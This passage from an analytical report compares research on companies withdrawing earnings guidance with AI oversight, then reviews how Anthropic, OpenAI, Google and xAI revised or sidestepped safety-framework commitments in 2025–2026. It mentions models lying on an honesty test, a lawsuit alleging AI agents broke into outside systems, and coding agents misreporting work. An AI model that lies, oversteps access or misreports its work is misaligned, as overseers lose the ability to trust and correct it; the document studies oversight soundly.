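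Aaron had to read company announcements to arrive at this count. A commercial database listed 298 companies that might have resumed guidance, but more than half of them had published something else, such as a spending plan that they had never withdrawn. In many cases the database had also deleted guidance after a company withdrew it, so the company appeared never to have issued any.

Call and colleagues followed companies for longer, starting with 312 that had given quarterly earnings guidance regularly in 2018 and 2019. When the pandemic arrived, 132 carried on and 180 suspended guidance. By the end of 2021, 110 of the 180 had resumed and 70 had not. Abbott Laboratories and Bath & Body Works, for instance, both gave guidance every quarter until early 2020 and then stopped. Bath & Body Works resumed in early 2021, but Abbott had still not done so at the end of the year. Companies were giving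 up guidance at more than three times the usual rate.

If, as Call and colleagues argue, many of the 70 had long wanted to stop, the companies that stayed silent should be the ones that had gained least from guidance before the pandemic. Several of the results fit:

- They had met or beaten analysts' consensus forecasts less often.
- Analysts had revised their forecasts less in response to the companies' guidance.
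- Trading in their shares had been more concentrated around earnings announcements, which suggests investors who cared a lot about quarterly results. Managers often blame guidance for encouraging this.

Exposure to the pandemic does not explain which companies resumed guidance. On average, those that resumed and those that did not talked about the pandemic almost equally often in their calls. Call and colleagues found weak evidence that companies still silent at the end of 2020 were somewhat more exposed, but the link shrank with later cutoff dates and had disappeared by the end of 2021. The companies that stayed silent seem to have stopped giving guidance because of uncertainty, then continued to withhold it for other reasons.

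Other results fit the argument less well. Call and colleagues predicted that companies with a poor record of meeting their own guidance would be more willing to give it up, but found no significant difference. Less profitable companies were more likely to stay silent, which is closer to the older explanation that weak companies hide bad news. Companies at high risk of lawsuits were more likely to resume, perhaps because guidance makes a bad surprise less likely when earnings are announced.

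The evidence from share prices is also weaker than it appears. Six months after companies stopped giving guidance, shares in the pandemic group were on average 15.9% ahead of the market, while those of earlier stoppers were 2.2% behind. But the pandemic group had stopped just before an unusual recovery. Comparing it with the 110 companies that resumed guidance would have been more informative, since they went through the same recovery.

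Inertia could produce much of the same pattern, even if no manager had disliked guidance before the pandemic. Managers once had to decide to stop guiding and defend that decision, but after the withdrawals they had to do the same to start again, and those who had gained little from guidance had little reason to bother. The claim that a crisis can turn a temporary silence into a permanent one is therefore well supported, while the claim about motive is plausible but unproven. In the summer of 2020, outsiders could have better predicted which companies would resume guidance from each company's record with it before the pandemic than from how badly the pandemic had affected the company.

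### Guidance that leaves out the main risk

When new American tariffs unsettled companies' plans in spring 2025, few large companies withdrew guidance. Jenner & Block's *A Survey of How Public Companies are Providing Guidance* covered earnings releases from 100 S&P 500 companies, most issued in April and May. Only six of the companies had withdrawn their guidance or switched from annual to quarterly figures. In June 2020, by contrast, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 40% of S&P 500 companies had withdrawn theirs.

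But 22 of the 100 companies published guidance that left tariffs out. Anyone counting withdrawals would have recorded these companies as still giving guidance, even though their figures excluded what many investors most wanted to know. Two of the 22 separately estimated what tariffs might cost, while the other 20 left analysts to estimate the cost themselves.

Suppose such a company expects to earn $5.00 a share before tariffs. One analyst copies the $5.00, another subtracts 40 cents for tariffs and a third subtracts 80 cents. The consensus is $4.60, but it mixes one forecast that excludes tariffs with two that include them. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what each analyst chose to include, not from the company's prospects. If all three copy the $5.00, their forecasts agree, but they have all ignored the tariff risk.

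Sixty companies said that their guidance took tariffs into account but did not say how much they had allowed for them. If the government then changed the rates, an analyst could not replace the company's old assumption with a new one. Analysts could make this adjustment for the 18 companies that included tariffs and gave a figure, and for the two that left tariffs out and gave a separate estimate. Jenner & Block did not measure the accuracy of any of these companies' forecasts, so the survey shows how common each practice was but not how much harm it did.

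### Forecasting without guidance in 2026

Better tools may now replace some of what guidance provides. *CAME* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts a company's revenue for the next quarter. It starts with a statistical forecast from past revenue and any available guidance. A language model then extracts relevant statements from the company's filings and earnings calls, and the system adjusts the forecast using these statements, similar past quarters and its own earlier errors.

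Wu and colleagues tested CAME on 336 quarterly results from 12 large technology companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, and grouped them by what guidance each company had given for the quarter. The errors below are percentages, averaged so that each company counts equally.

| Guidance on total revenue | Quarterly results | Error of statistical forecast | Error of CAME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
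| A figure or range | 165 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Indirect or in words only | 65 | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| None | 106 | 14.4% | 8.6% |

CAME helped most where there was no guidance, cutting the error by about 40%. Even so, its error there was more than twice as large as when the company had given a figure. The groups contain different companies and quarters, so guidance may not explain the whole gap. A company may decline to give a figure because its revenue is hard to predict. The table also doesn't show that vague guidance is worse than none, since Wu and colleagues designed CAME to make smaller adjustments when guidance was only in words.

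Much of the improvement came from a simple correction. In quarters without guidance, CAME checks whether its statistical forecasts were consistently too high or too low in earlier quarters of the same kind, and adjusts for this. Without that step, the error rose from 8.6% to 13.8%. The steps interact, so the difference is not an exact measure of the correction's contribution, but it suggests that forecasters who lose a source they relied on can gain a lot from a careful record of their past errors.

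The test covered companies that publish a great deal and attract close attention, and Wu and colleagues used some of the results from three of them to develop the method. CAME also made errors when extracting evidence from company statements. Two of the researchers and a colleague checked a sample of that evidence and found that CAME had treated good news for revenue as bad, or the reverse, in 10 of 110 cases.

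CAME's estimates are also not independent of the companies. It can work without their forecasts, but it still uses their filings and earnings calls. When Wu and colleagues removed both steps that use this material, the error in quarters without guidance rose from 8.6% to 12.8%.

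## How far does this evidence carry over to AI, and how can dependence be measured?

When companies stopped giving guidance, analysts could still make forecasts, but these generally became more scattered and less accurate. An AI overseer who loses a developer's figures could fare better than the analysts did, or much worse. A lot depends on how good the overseer's own evidence is and how heavily they had relied on the developer's.

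### How much weight should the developer's figure get?

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many days a skilled attacker would need to get past the filters on Heron, the invented model from the first section. The developer and the ministry's testers each have an estimate. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by its precision (one divided by its variance). Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts’ Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts’ Information Environment*, assume that financial analysts combine public and private information in this way.

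The developer has tested Heron for longer, so its estimate is typically off by half a day. That makes its variance 0.25 and its precision 4. The ministry's estimate is typically off by a whole day, so its precision is 1. The developer's figure therefore gets four-fifths of the weight. The precisions add, so the combined estimate has a precision of 5 and a variance of 0.2.

If the developer then stops publishing, the ministry has only its own estimate, and the variance rises to 1.0. Suppose instead the developer keeps publishing, but its figure is two days too high because its testers were less skilled than it thought. If the ministry doesn't notice, its combined estimate will be 1.6 days too high. The table compares this ministry with one that has invested enough in testing to match the developer's precision.

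| | Own precision 1 | Own precision 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the developer's figure | 80% | 50% |
| Variance with both estimates | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Variance after losing the developer's figure | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Shift from an unnoticed bias of 2 days | 1.6 days | 1.0 day |
| Expected squared error with that bias | 2.76 | 1.125 |

The last row is the variance plus the square of the shift, which lets us compare a biased figure with a missing one. Both ministries are worse off with the biased figure than with none. But the developer's figure is still better than none if its bias is below about 1.1 days for the first ministry or about 0.7 days for the second.

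Better testing also makes a bias easier to spot. Even if the developer were unbiased, chance errors would put the first ministry's estimate two or more days away from the developer's about one time in 14, so a gap of that size would be weak evidence of bias. For the second ministry, chance errors would produce such a gap about one time in 200.

All this assumes that the ministry's estimate is independent of the developer's. Suppose its testers only repeated attacks from a list the developer had given them, and so reproduced the developer's figure, errors included. The average of the two figures would still have a variance of 0.25, although the ministry would believe it was lower, and would carry the full two-day bias.

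People also don't weight evidence as carefully as the rule requires. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, used a language model to rewrite executives' remarks from earnings calls to stress one theme more while keeping the figures the same. Models trained on real calls then predicted what analysts would forecast and what the company would earn. When the remarks dwelt more on uncertainty, predicted earnings fell by 0.41% of the share price, but analysts' predicted forecasts fell by only 0.09%. The models also predicted that analysts would overreact to optimism. This evidence is indirect because no analyst read the altered remarks, but it suggests that an overseer may give too much weight to the optimistic tone of a system card and too little to its caveats.

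### Telling agreement from copying

An overseer who consults several assessors needs to know how much of their information comes from the same sources. Barron and colleagues worked out how to estimate this for analysts who forecast earnings, once the actual earnings are known. They assume that each analyst has some information that all of them share and some that nobody else has. Errors in private information differ between analysts, so they cause disagreement and partly cancel in the average forecast. Errors in shared information push every forecast the same way, so they cause no disagreement and averaging does not remove them.

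The method needs the number of forecasters (N), the dispersion of their forecasts measured as a variance (D), and the squared error of their average forecast (SE). D measures the private error. Averaging over N forecasters leaves only D/N of it, so SE minus D/N is the shared error. Adding the private and shared errors gives V, the uncertainty of a typical individual forecaster:

V = (1 − 1/N) × D + SE

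Shared part = (SE − D/N) / V

The next table applies this to three invented panels, each with five assessors.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersion (D) | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Squared error of the average (SE) | 4 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Individual uncertainty (V) | 4.8 | 9.8 | 1.25 |
| Shared part | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Panels A and C agree equally closely. Panel A's members agree because they share most of their error, as they would if everyone had copied one source, whereas panel C's members agree because their separate evidence is good. Someone who saw only the dispersion could not tell the two panels apart.

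Suppose that A and B are the same panel before and after a developer stops publishing detailed results. The shared error is 3.8 in both cases, so the whole increase in uncertainty comes from private errors, even though the assessors' own work has improved. If all the members' private information is equally good, its precision is D/V², which rises from 0.043 to 0.062. The precision of the shared information falls from 0.165 to 0.040. The assessors now give their own evidence 61% of the weight instead of 21%, so its errors affect their estimates more. Something similar may have happened to analysts, whose forecasts got worse after guidance stopped even as their research became more valuable to investors.

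Even professional analysts depend mostly on shared information at first. Barron and colleagues report that Byard (1998) used these measures and found that private information made up 20% of the total precision a year before companies announced their annual earnings, and 56% just before.

The method works only with averages over many forecasts. For the three analysts in the first section's invented example, it gives a shared part of 0.97 with guidance and −0.29 without it. The true shared part cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because the error in a single quarter can be small by luck.

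A high shared part does not prove that the developer is the source, because it can also arise when assessors copy each other or all use the same flawed public test. The method also assumes that whatever any two forecasters share, all of them share. If two government testers exchange results that the rest of the panel never see, the estimate will be wrong.

SE can't be calculated without an outcome. Dispersion then gives only a minimum for uncertainty, because it doesn't capture the error that assessors share. An overseer can still measure dependence by asking assessors for an estimate before and after they read the developer's report. An assessor who expects 6 days, reads that the developer found 10 and moves to 9 has given the developer's figure 75% of the weight. Feng and McVay used such revisions to measure how much weight analysts give to guidance.

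### What analysts have that AI overseers lack

Analysts can check their forecasts against a company's results every quarter, which gives them forty checks in ten years. Assessors of catastrophic risk get almost no such feedback. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe are about 99% likely if the first is right and about 90% likely if the second is, so seeing no catastrophe in that time would barely help us choose between them. Assessors can build a record on questions that do get answers, such as how the next model will score on a test, but being good at those doesn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes.

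Analysts also keep most of their evidence when a company stops giving guidance. The company still has to file its accounts, and an accounting firm still checks the annual figures against the books. An AI developer that stops publishing system cards withholds its results as well as its forecast. New laws require some disclosure, but most outside reviews of the evidence are arrangements between a developer and a reviewer it chooses.

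Brokerages reward analysts partly for accuracy, and clients can look up analysts' past forecasts. These incentives are imperfect, since analysts still gave extra weight to guidance before share offerings. Officials who assess AI have even less reason to depart from a developer's verdict. A false alarm can embarrass them within weeks, but if they underestimate a small risk of catastrophe, nobody may ever find out.

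Houston and colleagues could compare hundreds of companies, but only a few build the most advanced AI. If one of them stopped reporting, there would be only a handful of others to compare it with, and those might be changing their own reports at the same time, so nobody could estimate the effect in the way the earnings studies did. However, a small industry is easier to watch. Investors, who have thousands of companies to follow, were slow to notice missing guidance, whereas an overseer can keep a list of every figure that five or ten AI developers usually publish and see which have disappeared.

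AI overseers would probably lose more accuracy than analysts did, because they lack feedback and audited results, so the earnings studies are a poor guide to the size of the loss. An extra error of 0.03% of the share price has no equivalent in AI risk.

### Can investors' lawsuits keep developers honest?

Managers who give earnings guidance know that investors can sue over misleading statements. AI developers have faced less of this pressure over their safety claims, but that began to change for Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. American securities law is strictest about the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If it contains a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, the company may have to compensate buyers even if the mistake was honest. For other public statements, such as those in a system card,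 investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

In Anthropic's filing of 26 October, 93 of the 335 pages list risk factors, the things that could hurt the value of the shares, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts this part at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

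The State of AI, a news site, argues that these warnings deserve more attention than Anthropic's earlier ones because the company now makes them under legal liability, whereas the earlier ones did the company no harm and helped its reputation for caution. This argument has some merit. However, investors sue over risks that a company hid and rarely over risks that it exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. The list shows what Anthropic wants protection from, but not how likely it thinks each danger is, and the warnings that reporters quoted give no probabilities.

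The law also protects investors rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. A danger that would mainly harm outsiders without affecting the share price might not count as important to investors. Shareholders cannot easily force a change of policy either. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic says its governance may make directors hard to replace.

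Whether investors can sue over a safety claim depends heavily on how specific it is. Before the listing, Anthropic told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. American courts usually treat general praise like this as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A statement that a named filter covers all of a model's traffic is different, because someone could prove it false. If a company made that statement while knowing about a gap, and its shares fell when the gap became public, investors might have a case. Courts have also let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical after it had already happened.

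So securities law works best against specific claims that a company knows to be false. It does little about honest mistakes outside the registration statement, and it generally does not require a company to publish test results it would rather keep private. Google and Meta have long been listed, and AI is only part of their business, so a misleading safety claim may be less likely to move their share price.

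Liability can also make companies say less. Warren (2021), in *Analyst Coverage and Managers’ Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, cites Billings, Cedergren and Dube (2016), who found that after a lawsuit managers gave fewer but better forecasts and disclosed bad news sooner. An overseer might welcome that trade-off in a risk report, because an accurate warning is more useful than reassurance, but would have fewer figures to base an estimate on.

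People who own no shares can sue under other laws. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with allegations that AI agents broke into outside systems. The groups are seeking a court order instead of damages. If the case succeeds, developers will also face the risk of lawsuits from plaintiffs who lost no money on the stock market.

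### What companies report when fewer outsiders are watching

Outside assessors may improve a developer's own reports by checking them. This effect is hard to test among financial analysts, because they choose which companies to follow and may prefer those that would be open anyway. But between 2000 and 2008, 43 American brokers closed their research departments because research was no longer profitable. The closures left companies with one fewer analyst in more than 4,000 cases, for reasons unrelated to the companies' own prospects. Researchers could therefore compare these companies with similar ones that had lost none.

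*Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) found that companies with a history of giving guidance responded to the loss of an analyst by giving more. Their shares became harder to trade when the analyst left, but liquidity recovered about a quarter later. Companies that had never given guidance almost never started, and their shares stayed harder to trade. Only 57 gave guidance for the first time in the quarter after they lost an analyst. If developers behave similarly, those that already publish risk reports may publish more when outside testing shrinks, but those that don't are unlikely to start.

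Anantharaman and Zhang (2008), in *Cover Me*, studied 9,307 company-years from 1997 to 2006 and found that companies issued more public guidance after losing analysts only once a rule had banned them from giving information privately to favoured analysts and investors. Before the ban, managers may have contacted them privately instead. AI developers can still brief officials privately, so a developer worried about losing outside attention might respond in ways that the public and other assessors never see.

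Warren looked at 901 cases from a longer list of broker closures and mergers, running to 2012, and compared the year before each loss with the year after. Relative to similar companies, those that lost an analyst gave more forecasts, but their forecast errors grew by about 20% and the forecasts became more optimistic. The published version, *Voluntary Disclosure Quality and Analyst Coverage* (Warren, 2025), also reports less accurate forecasts.

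The decline was concentrated at companies where other checks were weak: those with few analysts to begin with, few committed long-term institutional shareholders, or unusually low audit fees. This fits the idea that managers take more liberties with their forecasts when fewer people are watching. Managers might also have learned from the departed analyst's questions and forecast worse without them. Warren found circumstantial evidence against an innocent explanation but could not observe intent. For an overseer, either explanation means a company's own figures deserve less weight after outside scrutiny falls. But accuracy declined at only 54% of the companies that lost an analyst, so the average is a weak guide to what any one developer would do.

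Scrutiny seems to constrain companies' numerical forecasts more than their wording. Warren also counted forward-looking statements in earnings press releases. After an analyst left, these became more positive but only about 2% more frequent, and the presence of other monitors made little difference. Warren's explanation is that hopeful sentences are hard to check afterwards, unlike a forecast of $2.00 a share. In AI, outside testing should therefore make the most difference to the reliability of results that others can rerun, such as Heron's 61%, and the least to that of verdicts such as "very low".

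Journalists may not make up for lost analyst coverage. Guest and Kim (2024), in *The media response to a loss of analyst coverage*, found some evidence that after a company lost an analyst, the press covered it less overall but more when it announced its earnings. Reporters seem to have turned to the company's own news after losing an outside source, which would make the public record more dependent on the company just as its guidance was becoming less accurate.

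Companies also changed their behavior after losing analysts. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2024) followed 303 companies through 35 broker closures and mergers and found that their toxic emissions rose by about 13% of a standard deviation relative to similar companies. The increase was larger where environmental regulators watched less closely. Analysts asked fewer environmental questions on earnings calls, and companies spent less on cutting pollution. These analysts were mainly interested in profits, so outside attention can restrain a company even when it isn't mainly directed at safety. By analogy, an AI developer that loses its outside testers might put less work into its safeguards as well as describe them less accurately.

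Of these studies, only Anantharaman and Zhang's covers increases in scrutiny as well as decreases. When the number of analysts rose, they found no significant change in how much guidance companies gave, but they did not measure the accuracy of that guidance. A government that wants to protect its estimates therefore has good evidence for keeping the outside testers it has, but much less evidence that adding new ones would improve developers' reports.

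## How have developers' safety frameworks been rewritten, reinterpreted or missed?

Overseers use safety frameworks to predict what developers will do if their models become more dangerous. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each gave overseers reason to doubt those predictions. The Midas Project is a campaign group that tracks developers' safety policies, and Model Republic, a newsletter tied to it, counts the conduct of all four companies as failures. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic because it keeps its old policies online, where anyone can compare the wording.

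### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not show that a model fell short of a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If the safeguards for that threshold weren't ready, it would use equally good temporary ones. If that failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its parameters. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was strong enough.

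A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without similar ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organisation GovAI, note that the 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". The promise was therefore always conditional, though many people took it to be binding.

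Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the promise. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
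| Safeguards not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal; pause in training | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Thresholds for automating AI research | Replacing an entry-level researcher; dramatically speeding up progress | Fitting two years of progress into one |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at the higher research threshold | Recommended for the industry |
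| Argument that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required at the lower research threshold | Recommended for the industry |
| Regular report on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | Not required | A roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the protections already in place.

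Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but both will be hard to recognise. In the first, it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Developers keep their best models and much of their security secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An overseer should not count on either promise taking effect.

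The rewrite also removed the lower research threshold, which overseers could have been tracking, just as Anthropic's models might have been about to reach it. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The new policy came two weeks later, but work on it had begun a year earlier, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic withdrew one anchor, the promise to pause, and redefined another, the research threshold.

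### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, worried that the old policy could distort the company's judgement. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have forced it to slow down or stop while its rivals carried on. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly ready. Karnofsky does not think they judged unreasonably. But people often fail to notice their own bias, and outsiders could not check these findings, so overseers have some reason to give less weight to older findings that a threshold had not been crossed.

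Karnofsky also saw no way for Anthropic to meet the old policy's security requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years. At the higher thresholds, the policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from thieves backed by governments, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. An easier requirement, to make it hard to trick the models into helping with biological weapons, had worked much better. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on a problem that some would otherwise have neglected.

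A developer can lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices to build weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that pauses during this period will look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

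According to Model Republic, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate the cost. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky concedes that the old policy looked more binding than it was, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

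Karnofsky's account suggests the old promise was partly an honest mistake. Its designers expected companies to object to anything they couldn't achieve, and expected the policy to be easy to revise. If so, the promise was already a poor guide, well before February 2026, to what Anthropic would do, and overseers who relied on it had the wrong expectations.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The April changes clarified the research threshold described earlier and allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees its mission, to request external reviews. Anthropic also added that it remained free to pause for reasons the policy did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That statement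 signals an intention but names no condition under which the company would pause.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the May version, the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. The new version therefore requires less harm but probably more ability. A model could cross either version without crossing the other, so Anthropic's February and August verdicts on these weapons were based on different tests. Anthropic listed the change in its August risk report.

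The July change concerns what counts as faster AI progress. The threshold requires the pace to double. In Anthropic's example, a field normally advances ninefold a year through more computing power and better methods. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold advance in one year, equal to two years of normal progress.

Suppose instead that chips run short, and that the yearly advance would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them. Ninefold is two threefold steps, so the tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Under version 3.4 the threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady pace may continue. That aim is sensible, but an official who wanted to know how far AI research already depended on AI would get no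 warning from this threshold.

Anthropic also now promises its full risk reports to fewer employees. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, it promised unredacted copies to all employees with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200, and lightly redacted copies to the rest. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some details as reasons. The change weakens one of the few checks on what public reports omit, because fewer employees will know what was left out.

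### A separate document for California

California's SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The newsletter Model Republic reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Model Republic calls the new document much thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

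Anthropic explains that it wants its main policy to focus on the worst dangers, and that laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. This is partly reasonable, since a document written for lawyers may be a poor guide for engineers. But a law that penalises a company for breaking its published commitments also gives the company a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. An official who cites Anthropic's detailed safeguards as legal duties may be relying on a document the law does not cover.

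### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Model Republic, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI opened its safety report by saying it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

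OpenAI defended the release by saying that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, each concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body had the job of settling the dispute before the release.

OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If safeguards apply only after the company has found this ability, and it can't test for it properly, the safeguards may never apply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework instead treated a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise. Under that rule, OpenAI's uncertainty would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

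This is a redefined anchor, even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant. The label "High" stayed the same, but an overseer who took it to mean the misalignment safeguards were in place would have been wrong. The reading also suited OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, so bias may have played a part, though nothing published proves it.

### Google's missing evaluation

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Model Republic, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

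The newsletter asked Google whether it had published a new risk evaluation. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which had shown the update to be safe. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Model Republic infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

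That inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Comparing the scores also exaggerates the change, because a mode that reasons for longer should beat the standard model even if nothing else is new. A model can also get much better at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. But the quoted rule depends on performance, not danger, and a gain this large makes it hard to argue that the rule did not apply.

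If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, since the quoted passage does not mention publication. In that case, it kept the results secret, and overseers had only its word that the tests existed and the results were good. If the first answer was also wrong about which model was running, the published evaluations described a different one.

### xAI's limit on lying

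xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller one in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version set an unusually clear limit. It relied on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

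One week later, according to Model Republic, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Model Republic objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. The objection is fair, because a coding agent that misreports its work can cause damage that nobody notices for some time.

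xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Model Republic calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so the figure presumably refers to lies. A result so close to the limit gives little reassurance. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that really lied 50% of the time could easily score 49%. A company can also train a model until it passes one known test without making it more honest elsewhere.

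xAI changed its rule after setting it, adding an exception for coding models. Unlike Google, it left the evidence in public view. Outsiders could compare the model's number with the one in the rule and see the conflict at once, without arguing over what a word meant. Numerical limits are easy to game, but overseers can at least tell when a company has passed one.

### How common is this?

The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A+ to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

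Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI got an F. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no full framework, got a D-, slightly lower than xAI, which had a framework but had apparently broken it. The institute noted that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

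The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute urged Anthropic to restore its pledge and to replace thresholds defined in words with numerical ones. It also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisers, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

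These grades are informed opinions, not measurements of risk. The experts worked from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, which means much of their evidence came from the developers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the seven experts agreed on Anthropic's B- or were split between an A and a D.

According to Model Republic's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effectiveness of these frameworks remains uncertain, and few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with them. The known breaches, which came to light because the companies had published enough for someone to notice a conflict, may therefore be a small share of the total.

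### When is it better to revise a rule than to keep it?

Some early rules made safety work worse. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late so that staff could improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months, because the short deadline had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. Holding Anthropic to the original schedule would probably have given overseers more test results of lower quality.

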